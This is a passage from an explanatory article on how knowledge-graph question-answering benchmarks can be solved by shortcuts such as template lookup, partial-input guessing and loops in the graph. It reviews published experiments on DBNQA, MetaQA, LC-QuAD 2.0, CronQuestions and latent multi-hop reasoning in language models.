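4. When the test question about Marie arrives, blank out her name, find the same pattern and follow its path from Marie to Warsaw and on to Poland.

The answer is correct even though no training question mentioned Marie, because the graph supplies her triples. The program took only a list of patterns and their paths from the training set, and that list works for any entity.

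The program doesn't need English either. Its score would stay the same if the builder replaced each template with its own arbitrary code, such as "Q17 [X]", in both sets.

A random split almost never keeps a template out of the training set. If 80% of questions go into training, a template with five questions has only a 0.03% chance of having none there. Splitting by head entity hardly changes this figure, because questions from the same template usually name different entities.

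Template lookup requires a graph. A model that answers from memory can recognise the template and still fail to give Marie Curie's birthplace.

### A baseline that can only pick templates

In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (2018), Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues built such a program for the related task of translating questions into SQL, the query language of most ordinary databases. They argue that if every test query also occurs in training with different names, the task is only "classification plus slot-filling".

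Their baseline is a small neural network that makes two predictions: which query from the training set to reuse, and which words of the question to put in its slots. It can't write a new query. They compared it with a model that writes queries word by word and can copy names from the question. They tested both on an ordinary question-level split and on a query split, which puts all questions with the same query, ignoring names, in the same set. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of their eight collections:

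| Collection | Questions per distinct query | Template baseline, question split | Copying model, question split | Copying model, query split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising (university courses) | 21.7 | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 95 | 100 | 4 |
| ATIS (flights) | 5.6 | 46 | 51 | 32 |
| Scholar (publications) | 4.2 | 52 | 59 | 5 |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 3.6 | 57 | 71 | 20 |
| Academic (publications) | 1.1 | 0 | 81 | 74 |

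By design, the baseline scores zero on every query split. On the question splits of the five collections that repeat their queries, it scored within 14 points of the copying model, and it beat that model on Advising. On Academic, where queries hardly ever repeat, the baseline got no questions right, and the copying model scored only seven points lower when the queries were new.

The copying model's errors suggest that it often picked from known queries too. Ignoring names, 675 of its 705 outputs on Advising's query split matched another query in the collection. On ATIS's query split, only 68 of 347 did, and the model more often wrote something new.

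People wrote most of these questions, so the problem also affects benchmarks that don't use templates. But template benchmarks are far more repetitive. In DBNQA, the large DBpedia benchmark, each source sentence accounts for about 160 questions on average.

### DBNQA with unseen templates

Linjordet and Balog used DBNQA to measure how much trained systems depend on familiar templates. One of its source questions is "Is Peter Piper Pizza in the pizza industry?" Removing the names gives the template "Is [B] in the [A] industry?", which produces questions such as "Is tiger aircraft in the aerospace industry?"

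They trained three recurrent neural networks to translate questions into SPARQL, the query language for DBpedia and Wikidata. These networks process a sentence one word at a time. Two of them also have attention, which lets the model draw on particular words of the question while it generates the query.

For comparison with earlier work, Linjordet and Balog first split the questions at random five times, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. They then made an unseen-template split based on LC-QuAD, the main source of DBNQA's templates, which has its own training and test sets. Their new test set contains the 148,397 questions generated from templates that were made from LC-QuAD's test questions. They took the validation set at random from the remaining questions, so it has the same templates as the training set. DBNQA doesn't record which template produced each question,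 so they matched questions to templates by wording and relations, which may have left some errors.

They scored the models with BLEU and perplexity, two measures from machine translation. BLEU counts how many sequences of one, two, three and four words in the output also occur in the reference. If p₁ to p₄ are the four proportions, then

BLEU = 100 × b × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

where b is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, in which case it is lower. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the reference query. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain at each word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, and 1 is perfect.

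| Model | Random split, BLEU | Familiar templates, BLEU | Unseen templates, BLEU | Familiar templates, perplexity | Unseen templates, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 62.5 | 65.0 | 41.1 | 2.33 | 11.86 |
| Global attention | 79.2 | 85.1 | 54.4 | 1.60 | 7.73 |
| Local attention | 80.5 | 84.7 | 54.6 | 1.61 | 9.01 |

The same trained models produced the scores for familiar and unseen templates, so differences in training can't explain the gap. Each model lost about 36% of its BLEU score on unseen templates. The scores had a standard deviation of less than two points across the five random splits, so drops of 24 to 31 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

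BLEU measures how much a generated query overlaps with the reference query, so a score of 54 does not mean that 54% of the queries were right. Suppose the reference is "SELECT ?x WHERE { Marie_Curie birthPlace ?x }" and a model writes "deathPlace" instead of "birthPlace". Seven of the eight tokens match, as do five of the seven two-token sequences, three of the six three-token sequences and two of the five four-token sequences. The BLEU score is 59, but the query returns the wrong place. Much of what the models got right on unseen templates could therefore be standard query syntax. LC-QuAD's questions have only 38 query shapes, so a template with new wording usually has a familiar shape.

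Linjordet and Balog conclude that the models generalise to some extent. When they increased the training data from 12.5% to 100% of the available questions, both models with attention improved on unseen templates as well as familiar ones. The model without attention improved in perplexity, but its BLEU score fell slightly on both kinds of template. The gains may partly reflect better handling of names, because extra questions from the same templates mainly add new entities.

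In another experiment, they moved half of the held-out LC-QuAD questions into training, which gave the models more templates to learn from. Perplexity on unseen templates improved for all three models, most for the one with local attention (from 9.01 to 6.57). BLEU rose by one to two points for two models and fell by one point for the third. The test set also changed, so these small differences are weak evidence.

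### MetaQA after one example per template

MetaQA, whose questions are about films, repeats its templates even more often. *Variational Reasoning for Question Answering with Knowledge Graph* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) introduced it partly because an earlier benchmark, WikiMovies, had so few templates that models could easily exploit them. But the paper kept the WikiMovies questions as MetaQA's one-hop part and used templates for the rest. MetaQA also has versions with machine-paraphrased and spoken questions, but the systems discussed below used the original text.

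Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *UniKGQA*, counted the templates:

| | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 161 | 210 | 150 |
| Training questions | 96,106 | 118,980 | 114,196 |
| Training questions per template | 597 | 567 | 761 |

Other papers give a much lower number. Thai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2022) write in *CBR-iKB* that MetaQA has 12 templates. They don't explain the figure, but they probably counted kinds of question instead of wordings. Zhang and colleagues designed 21 kinds of two-hop question, such as actor to film to director, and 15 kinds of three-hop question. With ten wordings for each kind, this gives the 210 and 150 templates that Jiang and colleagues found. For single-hop questions, another paper on MetaQA lists 13 links, such as film to director and director to film, which is close to the 12 in *CBR-iKB*. Counting kinds of question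 instead of wordings gives about 49 relation paths for the whole benchmark.

To find out how many examples a system needs, Jiang and colleagues trained three systems on one randomly chosen question per template, or 521 questions in total instead of 329,282. All three search the graph. The table gives Hits@1 in percent after training on all questions and on one per template:

| System | One hop, all | One hop, one each | Two hops, all | Two hops, one each | Three hops, all | Three hops, one each |
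|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSM | 97.1 | 94.8 | 99.9 | 97.0 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| TransferNet | 97.5 | 96.5 | 100 | 97.5 | 100 | 90.1 |
| UniKGQA | 97.5 | 97.1 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 99.1 | 92.6 |

Removing 99.8% of the training questions lowered the systems' scores by at most three points on one- and two-hop questions, and by seven to ten points on three-hop questions. A single example of each template provided almost all that the systems needed from the training set.

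*ReasoningLM* (2024), a later paper, repeats this procedure to "better reflect the reasoning capability" of the systems. The procedure makes the benchmark harder, but every test question still comes from a template the system has seen. The experiment measures how few examples a system needs, and can't show how the system would handle a new template.

Recognising the template isn't always enough to answer the question. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues' best system scored 97.5% on one-hop questions but only 62.5% on three-hop ones, and an older system, KV-MemNN, scored 10.1% on three hops. Both had hundreds of training examples per template. They probably had trouble following the path, which later systems do much more reliably.

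### Separating the wording from the search

Madani, Joseph and Srihari (2023), in *Domain Specific Question Answering Over Knowledge Graphs Using Logical Programming*, trained T5-small, a small language model, to write each question's relation path as a short logical query. They replaced the entity's name in the question with the placeholder "ENT", so the model never saw which entity the question was about. A program then put the name back and ran the query on the graph, so the model never had to follow the path itself.

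These are the percentages of questions answered correctly after training on different numbers of annotated questions, divided equally among the three path lengths:

| Annotated training questions | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 98.67 | 97.77 | 100 |
| 500 | 100 | 99.33 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With 1,000 examples, or 0.3% of the training set, the system made no errors. Madani and colleagues drew each training sample five times and reported the best result, so a typical sample would give a slightly worse one.

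They found three-hop questions easiest to learn and two-hop questions hardest, and explain that three-hop questions vary little in wording. The template counts support this explanation. After 250 examples, scores were highest for three hops (150 templates), followed by one hop (161) and two hops (210). For this system, a set was harder to learn because it had more wordings, rather than more hops.

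The experiment also shows that the model did more than memorise exact wordings. A sample of 250 questions includes only about 83 with three hops, so it can cover at most about 83 of the 150 three-hop templates. A system that recognised only wordings from training would have failed on the other templates, but this one answered every three-hop question correctly. It had probably learned from its original training text that "films" and "movies" mean the same thing, and could use this to match new wordings to 15 known paths.

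CBR-iKB, built by Thai and colleagues, comes even closer to the simple lookup program. It masks the entity's name and uses an existing language model to find the most similar training questions. It then follows their relation paths from the new question's entity and chooses the answer by a vote among the results. It reached 100% at all three path lengths, although they trained no part of it on MetaQA's questions. They acknowledge that the method is limited on questions that combine relations in a new way, because it assumes that a similar question already has a stored solution.

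### Large language models on LC-QuAD 2.0

In *FRASE*, Diallo and Zouaq (2025) tested more recent models on both the machine-made questions in LC-QuAD 2.0 and the human rewordings. They trained five language models with 3 to 37 billion parameters to write SPARQL queries from the machine-made questions. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did best overall.

They then tested Phi-4 in two harder settings. For unseen templates, they trained it again on 24 of the benchmark's 30 templates and tested it on the other six. For human rewording, they kept the original split, which has all 30 templates in every set, and changed only the wording of the test questions. Accuracy and F1 compare the answers that the written query returns with those of the reference query. All figures are percentages except BLEU:

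| Test questions | BLEU | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar templates, template wording | 86 | 37 | 46 |
| Unseen templates, template wording | 73 | 41 | 50 |
| Familiar templates, human rewording | 42 | 21 | 27 |

On unseen templates, BLEU fell by 13 points but accuracy and F1 rose by four. Diallo and Zouaq attribute this to query length. The reference queries in the unseen-template test set average 36 words, compared with 16 in training. Phi-4 tended to write shorter queries, which BLEU penalises, but these may have contained fewer errors and so returned more correct answers. Alternatively, the six held-out templates may have answers that are easier to get right. The two test sets contain different questions, so the rise doesn't show that unseen templates are harmless.

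This result also makes the DBNQA experiment harder to interpret. Linjordet and Balog reported only BLEU and perplexity, so their models' share of correct answers may have fallen by more or less than 36%.

Phi-4's F1 fell from 46 to 27 when people reworded the questions, although the relations and query templates were all familiar. The other four models also had lower BLEU and accuracy on the reworded questions, but one of them, Mistral 7B GritLM, lost only one point of F1. Phi-4's accuracy on the reworded questions is 21% in one of the paper's tables and 14% in another, so the exact size of its drop in accuracy is unclear.

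Unfamiliar wording explains only part of the loss. When Diallo and Zouaq trained Phi-4 on human rewordings instead, its F1 on reworded questions rose only to 32. Training on both versions raised it to 40, still below the 46 it had reached on template wording. Some rewordings may be vague or no longer match their query, as in other benchmarks whose questions people or models have rephrased.

Diallo and Zouaq propose improving generalisation by adding a description of each question's meaning to the input. For "What is the Chinese dynasty that replaced the Yuan dynasty?", the description names a "Replacing" situation in which the old item is the Yuan dynasty. With these descriptions in training and testing, Phi-4's F1 on unseen templates rose from 50 to 65. However, their program chooses the situation by looking up the relations in the reference query, even for test questions, so the descriptions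 reveal some information about which relations the correct query uses. A real user's question has no reference query, so the gain overstates what the method could achieve in practice.

### What counts as a new template

Studies of unseen templates can hold out very different things, depending on what the builder blanks out before deciding that two questions have the same template. For the question "Where was Marie Curie born?", the choices are:

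| What the builder blanks out | Questions that count as the same template | What is new in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Names in the question | Where was Pierre Curie born? | The wording |
| Names in the query | Also: What is the place of birth of Pierre Curie? | The relation path |
| Names and relations in the query | Also: Who is the spouse of Pierre Curie? | The shape of the query |

Linjordet and Balog held out wordings, and Finegan-Dollak and colleagues held out queries with the names removed. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) also removes the names of tables and columns, so queries with the same structure but different columns can't appear on both sides of the split. Diallo and Zouaq's 30 templates must be similarly broad, since they cover more than 30,000 questions.

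If the builder holds out whole shapes, a system may still have seen every relation in the test set many times and only need to arrange them differently, so this isn't always the stricter test. If the builder holds out single wordings, the same relation path can occur in training with different wording.

### Is recognising the template the skill being tested?

A defender of these benchmarks can reply that a graph-search system is supposed to turn language into a relation path. The graph contains the facts, so little remains to be done once the system has the right path. On this view, the task is classification, but that isn't a flaw.

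Finegan-Dollak and colleagues partly agree. They consider a question-level split reasonable if the dataset covers everything users might want to know about a subject, because the test then measures whether the system can handle different phrasings. Thai and colleagues point out that users of many applications ask similar questions about different entities. Someone who runs a film database may be satisfied with a system that recognises 49 kinds of question.

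The reply works only if the test questions are worded in new ways, as they are in *EHRSQL* (2023), a benchmark about hospital records. Its training, validation and test sets share every question template but no paraphrases, so a system has to recognise a familiar request in unfamiliar words. In MetaQA, the test questions repeat the training wordings exactly apart from the names, so the lookup program, which would work equally well with arbitrary codes in place of the wordings, can get a nearly perfect score. Madani and colleagues' model evidently could match new wordings to known paths, but the usual MetaQA score doesn't distinguish it from a system that can't.

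Even a test with new wordings can leave out compositional questions. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues point out that a system that can find the courses Professor Smith teaches and the courses that meet on Fridays should also be able to find Professor Smith's Friday courses. On their query split, the systems of 2018 mostly failed at such new combinations, even when they scored high on the question split.

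Newer systems can avoid training on the benchmark. *GRASP* (Walter and Bast, 2025), for example, gives a language model tools to search a graph and run trial queries. It achieved the best results to date on several Wikidata benchmarks and came close to the best systems on Freebase that use a few examples. Such a system can't have learned templates from the benchmark's training set, although the underlying model's original training data may have included published questions. Its scores are therefore better evidence that a system can work out a relation path from language than equal scores from a system trained on hundreds of questions per template.

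## Can a question be answered from only part of it?

A system may not need every part of a question to answer it, even if the template is new to the system. "What is the country of citizenship of Marie Curie?" contains a relation and a head entity, and a system can guess from either one. It can use the relation to give the most common answer to citizenship questions, or use the entity to name something that often occurs with Marie Curie in text, such as France, regardless of what the question asks.

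A partial-input baseline is a model that receives only part of each question. Researchers use its score to measure how many questions a system could guess correctly without the rest.

### Guessing from the relation

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 citizenship questions, each about a different person, and the gold answer is "United States" for 400 of them. A program that sees only "What is the country of citizenship of [X]?" can score 40% by always answering "United States". If it chose at random among 100 countries, it would score about 1%.

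A head-entity split doesn't prevent this. If the builder randomly assigns 800 people to training and 200 to the test set, about 40% of each group will be American. The share in the test set will fall between 34% and 46% in roughly 95% of such splits. The program can learn the most common answer from the training questions and use it for people it has never seen, because the guess doesn't depend on the person.

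For a benchmark with several relations, the best possible score from the relation alone is

Σᵣ w(r) · maxₐ p(a | r)

where w(r) is the share of questions that use relation r, and p(a | r) is the share of those questions with gold answer a. Suppose half the questions ask for citizenship and half ask for a person's mother, and nearly everyone has a different mother. The relation-only score is then about 20%, an average that hides the 40% on citizenship.

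A skewed set of answers also makes other scores harder to interpret. Two models could both score 55% on the citizenship questions in very different ways:

| Model | 400 questions with the answer "United States" | 600 other questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 25% of the answers and otherwise says "United States" | 100% | 25% | 55% |
| Knows 55% of the answers and otherwise declines to answer | 55% | 55% | 55% |

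The second model knows more than twice as many answers, but only the breakdown by gold answer reveals it.

### Guessing from the entity

A head-entity split makes it harder to guess the answer from the entity alone, because no training question names a test entity. A system can still guess from the spelling of the name, since "Genichi Kawakami" suggests Japan even to someone who has never heard of him. A pretrained language model can also use associations it learned from its pretraining text.

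### Spelling cues in true-or-false statements

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built a dataset in which neither the head entity nor the template reveals the answer. They wrote one template for each of 37 Wikidata relations and completed it twice for each head entity, once with the true tail and once with a tail that is true of another entity. For example, the dataset pairs the true statement that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army with the false statement that he served in the United States Marine Corps. A probe has to classify each statement as true or false using a language model's hidden states.

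The tail can still give a hint. If a builder made such pairs from the 1,000 citizenship questions and drew each false answer at random from other people's answers, "United States" would end 400 true statements but only about 240 false ones, because it can't be the false answer for an American. A statement ending in "United States" would then be true about 62% of the time.

The builder can remove this hint by using each answer equally often in true and false statements, as long as no answer is correct for more than half of the people. Wu and Wei probably used such a rule. They dropped a 38th relation because they could place false answers for only 758 of its 1,657 head entities, and drawing false answers at random would be unlikely to cause such a shortage.

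They also removed triples whose head and tail share a word. Even so, spelling revealed some answers for two test relations, "given name" and "subclass of". One pair gives Genichi Kawakami's first name as "Gen'ichi" (true) or "Angelo" (false), and a reader can choose correctly without knowing anything about him. The filter may have missed this pair because of the apostrophe. A classifier given one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 on "given name" and 0.61 on "subclass of".

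AUROC here measures how often a false statement scores higher than a true one. Suppose two false statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two true ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The false statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Since guessing gives 0.5, the cue is strong for "given name" and weak for "subclass of".

Wu and Wei's more elaborate probe scored 0.82 across the whole test set on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, slightly less than the classifier scored on given names. The probe scored 0.944 on the largest model.

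Wu and Wei kept both relations in the test set. They split the data by relation, so their probes had no training statements about given names or subclasses. A probe could still have learned from another relation, such as "family name", that a tail resembling the head is probably correct. The effect on the overall score also depends on how many of the 36,000 test statements come from the two relations.

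### The time condition in CronQuestions

Many questions in CronQuestions, the benchmark about dated facts, combine named entities with a condition about time, as in "Which movie won the Best Picture after The Godfather?" A system that ignores "after" would probably get this question wrong, because many films have won. But some questions could have far fewer possible answers. If the graph lists only two holders of an office and the question asks who held it before one of them, the other must be the answer, so a system can ignore "before" and still answer correctly.

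The three creators of CronQuestions stopped relying on it in 2022. All three co-wrote *TwiRGCN* (Sharma, Saxena and colleagues, 2022), which cites an analysis by Chen and colleagues from the same year. According to *TwiRGCN*'s summary of that analysis, the benchmark's automatic construction left spurious correlations that models can exploit to score well. Sharma and colleagues do not describe the correlations, but they point to a system that scored over 90%.

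Mavromatis, Subramanyam and colleagues (2022), in *TempoQR*, developed that system and compared it with several others. The table gives Hits@1 in percent:

| System | Use of dates | One fact needed | Several facts needed | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbedKGQA | Ignores the graph's dates | 29.0 | 28.6 | 28.8 |
| CronKGQA | Learns entity and date vectors from dated facts | 98.7 | 39.2 | 64.7 |
| EntityQR | Also puts these vectors into the question | 99.0 | 56.2 | 74.5 |
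| TempoQR-Hard | Also looks up dates for the named entities | 99.0 | 86.4 | 91.8 |

TempoQR-Hard's high score is weak evidence of a shortcut, because looking up dates in the graph is a legitimate way to answer. When Mavromatis and colleagues removed the dates from about 80% of the facts it could look up, its score fell to about the level of EntityQR, so the looked-up dates had contributed about 17 points. The remaining 74.5% doesn't measure what a system can achieve without information about time, because EntityQR's vectors come from dated facts.

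EmbedKGQA is closer to a partial-input baseline because it ignores the graph's dates, although it still receives the full wording of the question. It correctly answered 41.1% of the questions whose answer is an entity and 5.7% of those whose answer is a date. A model can therefore answer a fair number of questions without the dates, partly because questions such as "Name a teammate of Thierry Henry in Arsenal" have many correct answers.

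Mavromatis and colleagues also wrote new questions that combine two familiar conditions, such as which films won Best Picture after *The Godfather* and before *Forrest Gump*. No system reached 20% on them. This drop could mean that the systems rely on rules that work only for the benchmark's usual question types, but the new questions are also harder. TempoQR-Hard keeps only the earliest and latest dates it finds, which may not be enough for two conditions. A more direct test would change "before" to "after" in the original questions and check whether the system's answer changes when it should.

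Sharma and colleagues switched to TimeQuestions, a set of about 13,500 manually curated questions on which the earlier systems did poorly. CronQuestions is still in use. *Temporal Evidence Chain for Temporal Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Liu, 2026) reports state-of-the-art results on it, with the largest gains on complex questions.

### Two-hop questions without written reasoning

A language model can answer a two-hop question without first writing down the bridge entity. If it answers correctly, it may have recalled and combined both facts internally, or it may have reached the answer without using the bridge entity.

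Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, show how part of a question can be enough to answer it. Their example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model is meant to get from Johansson to 1984 and then to the United States. However, it may link Johansson to the United States because she is American, or name the country because it is a common answer to such questions.

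**Removing parts of the question.** Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, generated 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata with handwritten templates. They gave each model two shortened versions of every query:

| Prompt | What is missing | What a correct answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The spouse of the performer of Imagine is | Nothing | The model may have combined both facts |
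| The spouse of the performer is | The head entity | Yoko Ono is a common answer |
| The spouse of Imagine is | The first relation | The model connects the song directly with Yoko Ono |

Biran and colleagues removed a query from a model's test if the model answered either shortened prompt correctly. This left 70,334 queries for LLaMA 3 70B, the fewest of any model, and 74,056 for Pythia 12B, the most, so each model could guess 10% to 14% of the answers from part of the query. Guessable queries may make up a much larger share of a model's correct answers, because these percentages are shares of all queries, including those the model gets wrong.

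Yang and colleagues combined a similar test with a search of training text. They chose well-known facts that people rarely mention together, and excluded entities whose names reveal the bridge, such as the University of Washington. They also left out comparison questions, because a model can easily guess a yes-or-no answer. This produced about 100,000 test cases. They then searched 4.8 billion documents and discarded every case whose head entity and answer occurred in the same document, which left 7,232 cases.

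For each model, they also discarded queries that it answered correctly both in full and in a shortened form. One shortened form omitted the head entity, and the other omitted the head entity and the first relation. They counted only queries for which the model knew both single facts, and excluded replies that included the bridge entity or listed several possible answers. The table gives the percentage of the remaining queries that the two best models answered correctly:

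| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 82.6 | 84.5 |
| Year | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| All types | 8.4 | 7.6 |

The overall figures are close to the results for years because 6,975 of the 7,232 queries have a year as the bridge, while 166 have a country. A benchmark with more country queries would have given the same models a much higher overall score. Yang and colleagues suggest that models do better with countries because the training text more often presents the relevant facts together. A person's or university's name can also hint at the country, so a model may not always need to recall the first fact.

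The low overall score did not come from missing facts. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, it answered 92.8% correctly.

To see how much their precautions mattered, Yang and colleagues built a second dataset with nearly the same mix of relations but no protection against shortcuts. On average, models scored about three times as high on it. Some of this difference may come from better-known entities, which are more likely to occur together in text.

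These percentages describe models from 2024, and newer models may combine facts more reliably. The filters also need to be rerun for each new model, because its training text may include a head entity and an answer together where earlier models' text did not. To reduce this risk, Yang and colleagues replaced the head entities in their paper's example queries with a placeholder, but the dataset itself is public.

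In *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted how often shortcuts were available in 3,000 existing questions with two to four hops. In more than two thirds of the questions, the first entity and the answer occurred together somewhere in Wikipedia. For example, the answer to where the manufacturer of Fanta has its headquarters is Atlanta, and "Fanta" and "Atlanta" occurred together 25,834 times.

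Yang and colleagues found a similar overlap for 85% of the queries in Compositional Celebrities, an older two-hop dataset. In three of its 17 categories, including the capital of a person's country, the overlap was 100%. Both counts probably overstate how many questions are open to a shortcut, because a single shared passage is enough for a question to be counted, and a model may not learn anything from one passage.

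### Does a correct guess show that the model used a shortcut?

A correct answer to a shortened question shows only that the model could have used a shortcut on the full question, not that it did. Someone who knows that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and was married to Yoko Ono would probably also name her in response to the shortened "The spouse of Imagine is". A filter that removes the full question for this reason may therefore remove a case of real two-hop reasoning.

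Such filters also tend to remove questions about famous entities, which models answer most accurately, so scores on the remaining queries may understate a model's ability. The filters can also miss shortcuts that combine a weak hint from the entity with another from the relation, because a model that needs both hints may fail on each shortened prompt and still guess correctly on the full query.

The objection matters less for judging a benchmark. If a model can answer a question without its head entity, a correct answer is weak evidence of two-hop reasoning, however the model reached it. Finding out how the model reached it requires a different kind of experiment.

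Ju and colleagues used knowledge editing, which changes a fact stored in a model. If an edit changes the host of the next Olympic Games from Japan to France, the model's answer about the host continent should change from Asia to Europe. A model that still answers "Asia" may have a direct association between the Games and Asia. Ju and colleagues attribute about 20% of failures on multi-hop questions after editing to such shortcuts. The entities in these cases tended to occur together more often. The results come from two older models, GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B, and failed edits are a special case, so the 20% doesn't show how often models use shortcuts on ordinary questions.

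Biran and colleagues looked for the bridge entity inside the models. They copied the hidden state at the end of the phrase "the performer of Imagine" into another prompt and checked whether the model then generated "John Lennon". Across six models, this worked for 46% to 75% of the two-hop queries they answered correctly, which suggests that the models often identify the bridge entity. But it also worked for 41% to 78% of the queries they answered wrongly even though they could recall both facts. Finding the bridge entity in the hidden state therefore doesn't establish that the model used it to reach the answer.

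In *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024), researchers identified the neurons that contributed most to each single fact, then set them to zero while the model answered a two-hop question. When they switched off the neurons for both facts, three models got 64% to 92% of their previously correct answers wrong, compared with 4% to 26% when the same number of random neurons were switched off.

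This seems to show that the models relied on both facts, but the second fact has the same answer as the whole question. The neurons that help produce "Yoko Ono" could be necessary even if the model reached her name by a shortcut. Switching off only the neurons for the first fact is more informative, and it reversed just 32% to 38% of the correct answers. In the other cases, the model may have used a shortcut, or the method may have missed some neurons that store the first fact.

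The clearest evidence that a model can combine facts without this shortcut comes from OLMo 7B, whose training text is public. Yang and colleagues examined 557 versions of it saved during training. They found 110 queries for which the model could recall both facts at some point, did not appear to be guessing, and had not been trained on any sequence containing both the head entity and the answer. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the individual facts first.

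## Does a longer path make a question harder?

Benchmark builders often treat path length as a measure of difficulty. *GRADE* (2025) sorts questions with two to five hops into difficulty levels, assuming that a longer path requires a system to connect more evidence. But accuracy doesn't always fall as paths get longer. In *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025), five language models became less accurate as the number of hops rose. *DTKG* (2025) reports that its system correctly answered 84.2% of one-hop, 83.6% of two-hop and 94.5% of three-hop questions. In *CrossModalQA* (2026), a benchmark that combines text and images, models did worse with three hops than with two or four.

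A system may need fewer steps to answer a question than the benchmark's builder followed to write it, and questions with different path lengths usually differ in other ways.

### Three hops on the Curie graph

The Curie graph contains ten different three-hop paths. Only three of them lead to an answer that is really three hops away from the named entity:

| Number of paths | Example (gold answer) | Shortest route to the answer |
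|---|---|---|
| 5 | What is the place of birth of the spouse of the spouse of Marie Curie? (Warsaw) | One hop: Marie's own place of birth |
| 1 | What is the place of birth of the spouse of the mother of Irène Joliot-Curie? (Paris) | One hop: Irène's own place of birth |
| 1 | What is the country of the place of birth of the spouse of Irène Joliot-Curie? (France) | Two hops: the country of Irène's own place of birth |
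| 3 | What is the country of the place of birth of the mother of Irène Joliot-Curie? (Poland) | Three hops |

The five questions in the top row all contain "the spouse of the spouse of", which leads back to the person it started from. Dhankhar and colleagues exclude relations like "spouse" from MegaWikiQA, but "country" and "capital" can form a similar loop. "What is the capital of the country of the place of birth of Pierre Curie?" goes from Paris to France and back to Paris. *GRADE* avoids these loops by using only the shortest paths between two entities.

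A later hop can also make the answer easier to guess. Paris, Lyon and Marseille are all in France, so a system that wrongly gives Lyon as the birthplace of someone born in Paris still gets the country of birth right. *OpenSearch-VL* (2026), which generates questions from links between Wikipedia pages, skips every page with more than 10,000 incoming links, including those of many countries, because paths through such pages often lead to several valid answers. This rule also removes many easy guesses. The paper limits paths to four hops because longer ones rarely pass its checks that the answer is unique and that no clue gives it away.

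If the scoring accepts any of several gold answers, a system needs to find only one of them. Hernandez and colleagues found that a random walk ended at a correct answer for 6.9% of MetaQA's questions, although the graph has 43,234 entities. On the single-answer version of their own Wikidata benchmark, the figure was 0.6%. Having several correct answers explains only part of this difference, because MetaQA's entities also have far fewer links for the walk to follow.

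### What else changes with the number of hops

Template wording can reveal the path length. In MegaWikiQA, a system can tell how many links to follow by counting the nested "the … of" phrases. Longer questions can also have less varied wording, as in MetaQA, where three-hop questions were the easiest for one system to learn.

When a builder words questions more freely, a question may leave out part of the path. *HopRefusalBench* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, includes an audit for such omissions. The auditor counts a hop only if the question contains a clue that would force a solver to follow it. "The spouse of the spouse of" still counts as two hops, because the auditor checks what the wording expresses, not whether a shorter route exists.

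Comparing questions by hop count can mean comparing different benchmarks. All 82 of Canedo's one- and two-hop questions come from LC-QuAD 2.0, and all 43 longer ones come from QALD. The QALD questions also have more gold answers, 7.70 on average compared with 3.12. The differences in scores between the two groups therefore can't be attributed to path length alone, and Canedo warns that other studies that pool benchmarks may have the same problem.

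The dip at three hops in *CrossModalQA* probably has a similar cause. Most of its hardest questions, which ask about sets of images, happen to need three hops.

### Correct answers from other paths

Hernandez and colleagues checked whether systems that walk through a graph follow the path the question describes. They measured the overlap between the relations a system followed and those on the reference path, ignoring order, on a scale from 0 (none in common) to 1 (the same relations). They compared these systems with a random walk and with a program that is given the gold answer and takes the shortest route to it without using the question.

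| System | Family questions, correct | Family questions, overlap | Wikidata questions, correct | Wikidata questions, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | 94.1% | 0.44 | 88.0% | 0.83 |
| MultiHopKG | 91.8% | 0.27 | 72.2% | 0.34 |
| SQUIRE | 40.9% | 0.61 | 60.4% | 0.84 |
| Random walk | – | 0.26 | – | 0.06 |
| Shortest route to the gold answer | – | 0.35 | – | 0.50 |

MultiHopKG answered 92% of the family questions correctly, but the relations it followed matched the reference path hardly better than a random walk. SQUIRE followed the reference relations more closely but answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

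A different path can still be correct. The family graph has only 24 people with many links between them, and "the son of her husband" may be the same person as "her son". Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that there may be valid routes besides their reference paths. Still, MultiHopKG's results show that a high score on three-hop questions is weak evidence that a system followed the three links.

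### When most links are already known

A system may also have most of a path's links from training. Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?*, measured how often this happens in complex query answering. In this task, the system receives a formal query instead of an English question, so it can't exploit the wording. Its graph is incomplete because the builder has set some triples aside at random for testing. The benchmarks exclude any answer that a system could reach through training triples alone, so each remaining answer requires at least one missing link.

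If the builder removes (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw) from the Curie graph, the path from Irène to her mother, Warsaw and Poland has one missing link, and the system can look up the other two. Gregucci and colleagues call this partial inference. In full inference, every link on the path is missing. If several paths lead to an answer, Gregucci and colleagues count the one with the fewest missing links.

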